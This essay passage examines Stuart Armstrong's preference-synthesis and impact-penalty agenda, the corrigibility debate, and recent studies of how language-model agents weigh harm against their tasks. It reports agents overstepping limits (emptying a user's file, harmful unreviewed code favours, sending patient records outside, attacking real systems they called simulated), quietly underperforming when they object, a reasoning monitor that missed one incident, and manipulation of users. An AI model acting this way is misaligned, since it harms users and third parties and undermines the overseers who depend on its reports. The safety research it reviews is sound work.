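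A commenter on *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* imagined a person with one partial preference about good worlds and another about bad worlds. Suppose this person prefers gardens to no gardens when everyone is well fed, and shelter to no shelter during a famine, both with strength 1. Equal averages give these values:

| World | Value |
|---|---|
| Well fed, gardens | ½ |
| Well fed, no gardens | −½ |
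| Famine, shelter | ½ |
| Famine, no shelter | −½ |

An AI maximising this function would choose a famine in which people had shelter over a well-fed world without gardens. Adding one strong preference for the well-fed world in this comparison would fix the ranking, but someone would first have to notice that the comparison is missing.

The same thing happens in Armstrong's largest worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), in which a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot thinks it is bad, with strength 1, for an egg to move one square along the belt or off the end. It has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. Intuitively, an egg on the four squares should be worth 0, −1, −2 and −3, and an egg that has left the room −4. Setting the averages equal instead gives 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, values that Armstrong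 calls very odd. An egg at the start of the belt is worth two points more than an egg on the floor, although the robot never expressed any liking for the belt.

### One preference of absurd strength

The yellow-light function, U_y, tests whether the fit can handle an extreme penalty. Suppose a person prefers peace to war with strength 10, whether the yellow light is on or off in peacetime. The person also prefers peace without the light to peace with it, with strength M. Under Armstrong's formula, switching on the light lowers utility by M²/(M + 5), and the utility of peace with the light on exceeds that of war by 10 minus half of that loss.

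| Strength M | Loss from the light | Loss from war, starting with the light off | Peace with the light on, relative to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 10.08 | 9.92 above |
| 10 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 6.67 above |
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 2 above |
| 100 | 95.24 | 57.62 | 37.62 below |
| 1,000,000 | 999,995 | 500,007.5 | 499,987.5 below |

The order reverses once M exceeds about 24. Above that value, an AI would start a war to avoid a yellow light, even though the person explicitly ranked the light above war. Giving strong preferences more weight has little effect on this reversal, which happens at 30 if all errors count equally.

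Least squares therefore does not protect against an absurd strength, and is known in statistics to be sensitive to outliers. The protection has to come from how the designer measures and limits strengths. A cap of 20 on every strength would preserve the order here, even if the AI counted the dislike of the light a thousand times. But this works only because the war preferences have a strength of 10. If the person's preference against war had a true strength of 1,000, the cap would cut it to 20, the same as the dislike of the light.

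A better remedy is to ask about gambles between the light and war, which measure one preference against the other. But a commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* pointed out that people find it hard to use a scale consistently across several orders of magnitude, often without realising it, and wanted the AI to learn about this from something other than survey answers.

### Rescaling, and the spike objection

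Armstrong's agenda also rescales the functions before weighting them. Rescaling removes the number 10^(10^10) from U_y, but different rules replace it with very different numbers. Under the mean-max rule, which Armstrong was using in 2019, the best outcome gets 1 and the average outcome gets 0. The journal article *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that giving the utility functions equal variance is the most plausible way to give each person or moral theory equal influence.

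Take a function that cares only whether a yellow light is on, and average over all worlds in the model equally. The gap between "off" and "on" is then:

| Rule | Light on in half of all worlds | Light on in one world in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-max | 2 | 1,000 |
| Equal variance | 2 | 31.6 |

Under the mean-max rule, a rare yellow light is 500 times as bad as a common one, and its score depends on how the designer has divided up the possible worlds. *Toy model piece #2* defends this feature on the grounds that a function that penalises a single world rules out only that world when it dominates the total, so the choice among almost all the others still depends on the other functions. This is reasonable if the AI can avoid the penalised world without giving up anything else, but not if avoiding it means starting a war.

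A commenter on Armstrong's post *Very different very adequate outcomes* raised a different problem. The post considers a mixture of two functions, one for a person's preferences and one for their pleasure. The commenter objected that if one function has a big spike, rescaling makes it nearly flat everywhere else. People have more capacity for severe pain than for extreme pleasure, so the pleasure function has a large downward spike.

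Suppose the worst pain scores −1,000, mild misery −10 and great pleasure 10. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, mild misery becomes 0.98 and great pleasure 1, so the whole range of ordinary happiness covers only 0.02 of the scale. If the preference function has no such downward spike and the AI weights both functions equally, it will make someone mildly miserable for life if that raises their preference score by 0.03. The commenter thought this much better than many other outcomes, but still not very good. The mean-max rule avoids this case but has the same trouble with upward spikes.

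This objection also shows why a designer should look for absurd penalties before rescaling. If a function for human welfare contains one enormous penalty for yellow lights, rescaling it shrinks the differences in value it assigns to everything else to almost nothing. Armstrong replied to a related question that people could rank the intensity of their preferences against that of their enjoyments, and that the method only had to give results that aren't crazy. That standard is easy to meet for everyday choices, but the enormous penalty comes from extreme situations, where people's judgements of intensity are least reliable.

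### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing to be more generous. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences, and they change the strengths of ordinary preferences before the AI combines them. In the sorting example, the robot prefers a cube in the cube bin to one in the egg bin with strength 20, and prefers the cube bin to the floor and the floor to the egg bin with strength 12 each. Its preferences about eggs are the same with the bins swapped, but each is weaker by 3. The fitted utility function gives 10.46 points for correctly sorting a cube and 8.60 for an egg.

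The robot then gets two meta-preferences:

- Its preferences about cubes and eggs should be symmetrical (strength 1). This takes 1 from each cube strength and adds 1 to each egg strength, so the new fit gives about 9.84 for a cube and 9.22 for an egg.
- Only preferences about the bins should count (strength 2). The preferences about the conveyor belt have strengths of 2 and 1, so this removes them completely, along with the odd values for eggs on the belt.

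The second result depends on the meta-preference Armstrong gave the robot, which happened to remove the error. A real person might have no meta-preference that does this. *Toy model #6* proposes making rationality an explicit part of the process by using one-step hypotheticals to find out how a person would resolve a contradiction between lower-level preferences.

Meta-preferences can also refer to themselves. "Simple preferences should count for more" is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own strength. Armstrong therefore orders meta-preferences and lets each one affect only those below it. He has no solution for people who reject any account of their values that a computer has worked out for them, whatever the account contains. He expects nearly everyone to do this, and in the interview he put it as "The best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used." He compares this case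 to a Gödel sentence, a mathematical statement that refers to its own unprovability.

Armstrong also refuses to apply meta-preferences repeatedly until nothing changes. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate, becomes so, and then wants to be more compassionate again. Eventually this person values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes the humans because they damage mountains. Each change follows from the preferences he held just before it, but the original Armstrong would be horrified by the outcome. His procedure therefore tries to stay close to the starting preferences, even if that makes it less elegant. He acknowledges that an evil person's utility function will therefore be evil.

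### Sums and smooth minimums

Adding preferences lets an AI sacrifice one completely if the others gain enough. Armstrong's default is to add preferences about the world but to combine preferences about a person's own identity, which he considers more fragile, with a smooth minimum. For two values V₁ and V₂, this is

−(1/λ) × ln( e^(−λV₁) + e^(−λV₂) )

where a larger λ brings the result closer to the lower value. Suppose one plan gives the two preferences 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. The totals are 10 and 8, so a sum favours the first plan. With λ = 1, the smooth minimums are about 0 and 3.3, which favours the second.

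Armstrong suggests in *Very different very adequate outcomes* that a smooth minimum might suit human values generally, because people seem to mind losing something they value more than they enjoy gaining it. But a smooth minimum makes both scaling problems worse. If U_y keeps its penalty of 10^(10^10), a yellow light makes U_y by far the lowest value, and the other utilities no longer matter. If pleasure runs from 0 to 1 with a spike for severe pain, a mildly miserable person still scores 0.98, so the AI treats pleasure as well satisfied and focuses on whatever scores lower.

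### Does a preference against killing everyone prevent disaster?

Armstrong thinks the most obvious way for the procedure to end in disaster is by giving some preferences too much priority over others. He argues that the procedure offers some protection against this, because it includes people's very general preferences along with their narrow ones. If preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth combined into a reason to kill everyone, a strong preference against killing everyone would weigh against that result.

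How well this works depends on how strong each preference is. Suppose the AI extends the three narrow preferences badly, so that each favours an empty world by 4 points. The preference against killing everyone outweighs them only if its strength is above 12. A designer who caps strengths to limit the preference against yellow lights also caps this one, and adding more narrow preferences makes it easier for their total to exceed the cap. The designer needs "don't kill everyone" to be enormously strong and "no yellow lights" to be weak, which brings back the problem of measuring strengths.

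Armstrong also argues that a clever AI would recognise the failures people can recognise. For example, people can see that their preferences don't endorse total loneliness, so the AI should see that it shouldn't end all human contact just because contact is sometimes painful. A reader objected that if a separate algorithm produces the utility function, the AI's intelligence can't improve it. Armstrong proposed giving the AI the definition of the ideal procedure and letting it find the best approximation. That would reduce calculation errors, but greater intelligence wouldn't correct a definition that gives preferences the wrong strengths.

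Armstrong also expects small changes in the procedure to change the outcome a great deal without making it much worse. In *Very different very adequate outcomes*, he gives preferences a weight of q and pleasure a weight of 1 − q, and expects every q from 5% to 95% to produce an acceptable future. A commenter asked why 5% isn't close enough to zero to be a disaster. If preferences alone are the correct standard, a change in q that halves the future's value by that standard is as bad as a 50% risk of extinction. Armstrong answered that people's values are too vague for any exact q to be correct. That is reasonable for people with mixed feelings, but it doesn't justify putting the boundary at 5%, and he admitted that the argument was still hand-wavy.

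### Extending a comparison to every world

Before the AI can add preferences as the agenda describes, it has to extend each one far beyond the situation the person had in mind. Armstrong's example in the Future of Life Institute interview is the preference for seeing a film with a friend. If virtual reality could make people feel that others were present, the AI would have to decide how much interaction counts as being with a friend.

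In *Full toy model for preference learning*, purple cubes and purple eggs start to appear on the belt. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as partly a red cube and give it part of the reward, or use two spare bins for objects that fall between the categories. All three options are consistent with the robot's earlier preferences. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how machine learning extends the concepts, on the designer's defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences.

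Any of these will do for purple cubes. But for the reader who valued positive conscious experiences, the AI would need to know which physical systems have experiences. That reader suggested studying how people reason philosophically, in the hope of teaching an AI to do it. Armstrong wondered in reply whether partial preferences have to cover all worlds before the AI combines them. The least-squares fit uses only the comparisons people made, so they may not have to. However, this leaves more groups of outcomes unlinked, and the rule of equal averages relates those groups without any philosophical reasoning.

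### Whether values fit on one scale

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the aim of combining preferences into one utility function. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that an AI should satisfy them. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a utility function leaves out the meaning of those values and the possibility that some can't be measured on a common scale. They would learn reward functions only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off. For broader systems, they propose standards that suit the AI's social role, such as those for a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

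Armstrong accepts part of this, saying that his procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering an existing one. He also argues that a sufficiently complicated utility function can represent practically any pattern of preferences, including a strict rule, by assigning 1 if the AI keeps the rule and 0 if it doesn't. But this shows only that one number per outcome can reproduce a given pattern of choices, which doesn't help when a person has no settled choice. Thornley's agent with no preference between an egg and a wedding album would still get a definite ranking from the fit, and if no comparison linked the two, the ranking would come from equal averages.

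The objection is strong against a function that an AI maximises over the whole future. It matters less for a low-impact AI, because its designer can keep several functions. The alternatives Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list include utilities with several components and CP-nets.

### What researchers have built since 2019

The agenda has produced mainly worked examples. Armstrong chose the sorting robot's preferences by hand because he couldn't find a real machine-learning agent with suitably muddled ones, and he hoped later versions would replace this example. He illustrated the procedure with *Star Wars* in January 2020 and posted a possible preference algorithm in April 2021. In the agenda, he estimated at least a 10% chance that this route would lead to safe AI and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful for other methods.

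Armstrong's later work focuses on extending concepts to new situations, which he calls concept extrapolation. In 2023, he and colleagues at Aligned AI, a company he had co-founded, tested it on CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can't tell whether its goal is to get the coin or to go right. When the coin is somewhere else, ordinary agents often run past it. They showed that their agent could pursue the coin in the changed levels without new information about rewards. This is progress on the problem of the purple cubes, but the test involves one goal with two plausible readings and no conflicting preferences to weigh.

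Developers of language models have tested the combining step in a different form and on a far larger scale, by routinely fitting a single reward function to huge numbers of human comparisons. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the usual model assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is its utility and β measures how reliably they choose. The difference in utility between two options then depends on how consistently people prefer one, so nobody can simply state an absurdly strong preference.

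How consistently people choose one option over another is a poor measure of how much the choice matters to them. Suppose people choose a room without a yellow light over one with it 99% of the time, and peace over war 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the differences in utility are ln 99 ≈ 4.6 and ln 999 ≈ 6.9, so war comes out only one and a half times as bad as the light.

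## Relying on a model's learned judgement of side effects

A designer could also leave the reference set unwritten and rely on what a capable AI has already learned about the world. People do this when they ask a language model to tidy a folder without listing the files it must keep. The model has no penalty formula, but its training text contains a great deal about what people mind losing.

### Shah's objection and Armstrong's reply

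Rohin Shah defended this option in 2019, in the comments below *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. Shah accepted that someone can always construct a function like U_y, but argued that an AI that learns concepts that fit the world would probably not treat a penalty of 10^(10^10) for a yellow light as reasonable. Shah gave programming language research as an example of progress without a fully general solution. No program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop running, but engineers have tools that can tell for many of the programs people write.

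Shah also asked how much confidence Armstrong wanted. Shah agreed that if the aim is a justified belief that a first attempt at friendly AI has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, then somebody must define the set, which is much harder than the rest of the problem. For a less demanding standard, Shah thought informal reasoning could justify enough confidence.

Armstrong replied that his counterexamples were formal because the proposals he was criticising were often formal. As in his exchange with Turner, he said that somebody has to define "reasonable", at least to some extent, and this time he suggested using partial preferences to do so. Shah answered that ideas such as corrigibility had been informal from the start, and that people could reason about them without a formal definition.

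The two positions are fairly close. Even if Armstrong is right that the definition needs information about human values, a model trained on human writing has plenty of it. Shah's proposal offers no guarantee, so its merits depend on how such models behave, which tests can only partly establish. To be 95% sure that a system fails in fewer than one decision in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. For one in a billion, they need about three billion. Shah's figure was for the whole project rather than for single decisions, but testing alone will not reach that level of confidence for either.

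Researchers can now run at least the smaller tests, which hardly anyone could do in 2019 because no AI could recognise a broad enough range of everyday harms. An AI might identify which side effects matter but rank them inconsistently, or rank them sensibly but fail to follow the ranking when carrying out a task. The evidence on identification, ranking and behaviour therefore needs to be assessed separately.

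### Recognising harm

Language models are good at identifying harmful options. *ManagerBench* (2025) tests them on decisions where the option that best serves an operational goal also does harm, and many of the models chose that option. To check whether the models had misjudged the harm, the researchers gave them a task that people had already done, rating which of two options was more harmful on a seven-point scale. For scenarios in which people would get hurt, the average ratings ran from 1.07 to 2.99, where a low number means that the harmful option stood out clearly. For control scenarios, they ran from 3.61 to 5.17, around the neutral midpoint of 4. The models' ratings broadly matched the human ones, so a failure to recognize harm does not explain their choices.

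This supports Shah on the yellow light, although *ManagerBench* did not test judgements about light bulbs. A system that rates harm to people roughly as people do is unlikely to rate a light bulb as more important than a war.

### Fitting choices to one scale

A model that can tell which of two options is more harmful may still not rank many options consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single utility function could describe a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose the outcome they preferred from each pair shown, answering only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

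To turn the answers into numbers, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average m with a spread s. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (m_x − m_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages one point more than y and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. If no set of averages and spreads fits the answers well, the model has no stable scale.

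The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. The largest models also valued gambles at close to their expected utility.

Some of the values on these scales were odd. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted the curve

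U(N lives) = a × ln N + b

to each country. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them outright.

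The logarithm makes these exchange rates sensitive to small differences. Suppose the two countries have the same a. A rate of 10 to 1 then means that b is higher for Japan by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. If the difference in b stayed the same but the model responded half as strongly to the number of lives, a would halve and the rate would become 100 to 1. An extreme rate can therefore come from a strong bias between countries or from a weak response to numbers.

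Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object to the forced choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries in pairs, once on a four-point scale that required it to favour one country and once on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced a ranking, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o answered "no preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the format of the question. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not repeat the original analysis exactly.

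Their result weakens the claim that GPT-4o has settled views about the worth of different nationalities. But the ranking isn't pure noise, because a model with no leaning would have split its forced answers evenly. GPT-4o seems to have a slight leaning that appears only when it has no neutral option. That is harmless as long as a neutral option exists, but an AI that has to send the only available ambulance to one of two addresses doesn't have one.

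*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found the same issue in more than one model. It compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in detailed dilemmas. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to choose every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because only its firmer preferences counted. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

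These models, like people, have firm preferences about some things and none about others. Writing a model's own ranking into its instructions may not give it firm preferences about the rest. When Mahajan and colleagues tried this, it often made the model's choices match the ranking less well.

### Weighing harm against the task

A model can consistently rank a harm as bad and still cause it in order to complete its task. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. That is well above chance, but the fitted utilities still don't predict many of the models' choices.

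Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied the trade-off directly in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They first had it compare goals by how bad it would be to lose them, and harms by how severe it would be to commit them. One scale for each was almost enough. The fitted order agreed with the model's answers for 99% of pairs of goals and 98% of pairs of harms, and the harms broadly ran from minor disruptions to 100 deaths. They then gave the model a goal that it could keep only by committing a particular harm. A simple sum explained more than half the variation in cases they had held back:

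leaning towards harm = constant + β × importance of the goal − γ × severity of the harm

The leaning is measured in log-odds, so 0 means an even chance and each extra point multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 2.7.

This has the same form as Armstrong and Levinstein's score, u − μR. The model behaves roughly as if it had an impact penalty whose weight was set by training rather than by a designer. A severe harm makes the harmful answer less likely, but a sufficiently important goal makes it more likely again. The sum describes only one model's one-word answers, and the weights may differ in other models.

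Jaipersaud and Creager also varied how the model encountered the conflict and how it had to respond. It did harm more often when it had to respond by operating a software tool than when it could reply in text. It did harm less often when it had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox, but mostly because it never reached a decision, so the lower rate is little evidence about its judgement.

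Other tests use tasks that look innocent. In an example from *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), an AI summarises patient records in an overcrowded hospital. When a doctor presses for the next summary, the AI proposes sending the records to an outside service to speed things up, though nobody asked it to do anything harmful. The researchers found risky behaviour of this general kind across 21 AI agents, and adding safety instructions did not reliably prevent it. They argue that asking a model whether an action is ethical tells us little about what it will do when it can use tools.

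*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents complete a task but do damage along the way. In one example, a user wants a script that adds the contents of a second file to a first file and renumbers the lines, without adding the same material again if it is run twice. An agent meets this last requirement by emptying the second file. The merged file is correct, so the user may not notice the loss. On 150 tasks, the leading agents did what the user asked 95.1% of the time, but they did so without the harm in question only 37.0% of the time.

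Those figures don't show how often agents cause damage in everyday work, because the researchers searched for small wording changes that led weaker agents to cause harm and kept the best examples. The changes either left a constraint unstated or gave the agent more freedom to handle surprises, and in both cases the user has to rely on the agent's judgement. The stronger agents often made the same mistakes as the weaker ones.

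Awareness of harm can also lead a model to do worse work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares work that models produced under a prompt describing harmful consequences with work on the same tasks without those consequences. After the researchers removed outright refusals, the work with harmful consequences won only 40.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference in quality. Responding to harm by quietly doing worse work is unhelpful because the model's owner may never find out that it objected.

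### Favours that harm absent teams

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied side effects on people who are not present to object. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. Alice needs a change to one of Bob's files, and the rules require her to ask a reviewer, who stops responding. Bob can edit the file, so he could make the change for Alice without review, though nobody has told him to and he gains nothing from it.

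In "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, but a careful change does not. In one case, Alice needs codes padded to ten characters. Bob can change the shared function from eight characters to ten, which affects everyone who uses it, or add an optional width that defaults to eight. Hidden tests check whether the absent team's service still works.

Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks did harm, although a safe alternative always existed. The tests available to the agents did not reveal the harm, so some of it came from failing to look for it rather than from a willingness to cause damage. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked in the same code and did harm in at most 1.4% of its trap favours, while the other three models ranged from 25% to 75.2%. This suggests that careful habits were enough to avoid nearly all the damage.

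Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm in one model, GPT-6 Luna, on 200 trap tasks. Penalising favours that harmed the absent team cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. Bob did a favour on 70.5% of tasks, down from 77.5%. They also tried two kinds of feedback without a penalty. After something broke, one listed the files edited in the previous round, and the other identified the exact change responsible. The comparison below converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

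| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about harm | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback listing the edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Feedback identifying the harmful change | 174 | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, Bob did half as many harmful favours and more safe ones. So most of the improvement came from choosing safer changes, although he also helped less often. In one matched pair of runs, he dropped a favour that had been safe. Feedback that identified the harmful change reduced harm almost as much without making him less helpful. The penalty condition also included repeated feedback about harm, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

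Both methods worked by telling the agent what its learned judgement had missed. To do that, the researchers had to write tests for the absent teams' services, which amounts to writing a small reference set. The agent then used its learned judgement to find a safer way to give Alice what she needed, which a bare penalty could not do.

When the researchers put Bob under pressure by cutting his turns for each task from 15 to 8, he did about half as many favours, but the share that did harm stayed roughly the same.

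### Discounting the evidence of harm

A model can also fail to weigh a harm because it concludes that the harm isn't real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, meaning that the models tended to ignore or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

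The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding work, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model could read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, Mythos 5 more readily admitted that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

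The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, which makes it hard to predict what they would do in a real one. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack.

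The incidents expose a weakness in any penalty based on expected harm, which is that it depends on the AI's own estimate of how likely the harm is. Suppose an AI gains 1 point for finishing a task and loses 100 if doing so damages a real system. It should hold back whenever the chance that the system is real exceeds 1%. If wanting to finish pushes its estimate below 1%, it goes ahead, even though its values are exactly what the designer wanted. Improving the reference set would not help, because the error is in the probability estimate, not the utility function.

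### The yellow light and the emptied file

Shah's expectation about the yellow light has held up well. Capable models rank harms in a sensible order, and their mistakes look nothing like U_y. In the strangest results, such as the exchange rates between countries, the models put the wrong weights on things people care about. Armstrong is still right that nothing rules out an absurd function in principle, and a few hundred outcomes are a tiny sample of what an AI could bring about. But a designer who uses a current language model has much better reason to worry about the emptied file than about U_y.

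The agent that emptied the file already knew that files matter, but it either gave the file too little weight against a requirement in its instructions or didn't stop to consider it. Armstrong and Levinstein's designer also had difficulty setting the right weight, μ, but could see the number and change it. In a language model, the weight is implicit and can shift with the importance of the goal, the wording of the request and the way the model has to respond. Overman and Bayati's self-adjusting penalty could partly correct for this, but only for losses that somebody has defined and can observe.

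Having a second model check the first helps only if the second model's judgement is independent. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught the other main incidents but not the one with Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

A designer can also write down part of the judgement instead of leaving it all to the model. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels every tool an AI can use according to its effects. Some tools only calculate, some read information, some make changes that someone can correct later, and some do something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. Before using an irreversible tool, the AI must propose the action and wait for the user to agree. A simple program can check the record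 of what the AI did against the labels, without relying on a second model that the AI could persuade.

Training on these labels made small models more careful with familiar tools, but the caution only partly carried over to new tools. The models had learned to ask before using tools with particular names, and adding the labels to the descriptions of new tools helped only a little. The labels are also crude. Deleting a spam message and deleting a patient's only medical record both count as irreversible, so the rule requires the same confirmation for each.

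## Whether a partial specification is easier than specifying human values

Labelling tools as irreversible gives an AI a crude account of which effects matter. A reference set can give a finer one but still leaves out most of what people value. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong treats this as an advantage. He claims that finding a suitable set is "strictly easier" than defining a friendly utility function, one that an AI could safely maximise. One set can serve many value systems because people who disagree enormously about morality can still agree that an AI should not needlessly smash vases but can ignore air currents.

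Choosing a set of utility functions is no harder than defining a friendly one, because a designer who had a friendly function could make it the only member of the set. But choosing a set could still be nearly as hard. How much easier it is depends on how much information the set can leave out, and on whether designers can state the rest more easily.

### How much information a set can leave out

Suppose one villager values a forest for its own sake and another for its timber. An AI that maximises a utility function for the village needs to know whether to cut the trees down, while a low-impact AI only needs to know that large changes to the forest matter. Twenty disputes like this, each with two possible answers, give 2^20 combinations, or about a million. The maximiser has to act on one of them, but the low-impact AI can leave all 20 disputes open as long as it stays close to the baseline.

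This advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more powerful. Armstrong later discussed a task proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells. Suppose the AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human to correct the orbits would be a trivial effect compared with the mass involved, but nobody would want the AI to do it. If the AI makes the strawberries with tiny robots, it also has to decide who may use the robots afterwards. Armstrong concluded that an AI able to make all these trade-offs would know so much about human preferences that "it may as well be fully aligned anyway".

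That doesn't contradict his 2019 claim, but it leaves little of the advantage. A commenter replied with the example of Alice's personal assistant. If Alice asks for help but says to avoid anything she would consider catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt, a careful assistant can manage. If she asks the assistant to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximize it, the job is far harder and a mistake is far more dangerous. Shah agreed that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about human values, but called this a weak conclusion, since the 2020 language model GPT-3 already contained a great deal.

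Armstrong answered with the example of an AI that knows its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy. Either design would take the world into unfamiliar territory. Shah proposed that the AI explain the choice and ask. An assistant that can ask needs much less information in advance, but it needs a person with time to answer and a safe way to wait. The commenter who described Alice's assistant accepted that such an AI shouldn't drive a car or run an electricity grid. Simplified preferences may well be enough for a low-impact AI with a modest task and a safe default, but without those conditions the AI has to make the trade-offs itself.

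### Whether the remaining information is easier to state

People can agree about examples without being able to state the rule behind them. The advice about vases depends largely on what "needlessly" means. A robot may have to break a vase to reach a child in a fire, and nobody has a complete list of such needs. The advice about air currents also has exceptions, since air currents matter in an operating theatre.

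So Armstrong's evidence supports the claim about quantity better than the claim about ease of statement. But agreement helps a designer who teaches an AI by example. If a thousand people label the same hundred side effects and mostly agree, the designer can use their labels without deciding whose morality is right, and almost anyone can spot a mistake. Labels for the best possible future would conflict, and collecting more of them would not resolve the conflict.

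Armstrong extends his argument to other safety properties, including corrigibility. People with different values may agree that an AI should accept correction, but they also have to agree on what counts as correcting it freely.

### The billionaire's valet

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong describes corrigibility as roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. He won't get through them all, so his valet could steer the decision by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. Showing him a representative selection would be better, and asking what he wants to base the decision on would be better still.

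Suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery. The valet has to decide whether to coax him into admitting it. Or the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but be wrong about what he was like then. The valet could leave the decisions to the present man, the past man, or the man he imagines he was. If the billionaire instead wants to learn what makes a charity good, nearly anything the valet teaches him will shape his values, and many different lessons fit the vague ideas he starts with.

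A designer could forbid an AI from using methods such as threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid these, but that this achieves little if the AI can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. Corrigibility then has to depend on how the person's resulting beliefs and values compare with some ideal. Finding that ideal is almost the whole problem of learning human values. Armstrong allows that the AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes, but he concludes that strong, long-term corrigibility is part of the problem of human values, not a way around it.

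Paul Christiano, whose safety proposals relied on corrigibility, agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely. But he thought it could depend on what the AI is trying to do, rather than on its methods or on long-term outcomes. If asked, he would say he didn't want an AI to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop, and it would. An AI that hid its aim would have to lie, and then tell more elaborate lies as he kept asking questions. Christiano therefore expected a sharp difference between a corrigible AI and one working to deceive its user. He also expected a roughly corrigible AI to help people correct its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time.

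Armstrong replied that true answers can mislead. The valet could say, without lying, that he is trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Another commenter described a completely honest AI that gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. It offers to explain the case for and against some value, answers every question truthfully, and convinces the user of something wrong. If the AI follows the user's current views, it has no reason to return him to his earlier one.

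Christiano accepted that the AI should answer to the current user, and that the user's values could therefore change. He aimed for an AI that helps people in the way they want, but did not promise that it would prevent moral error. He pointed out that compulsory schooling and new kinds of work have also changed people's values in ways nobody chose.

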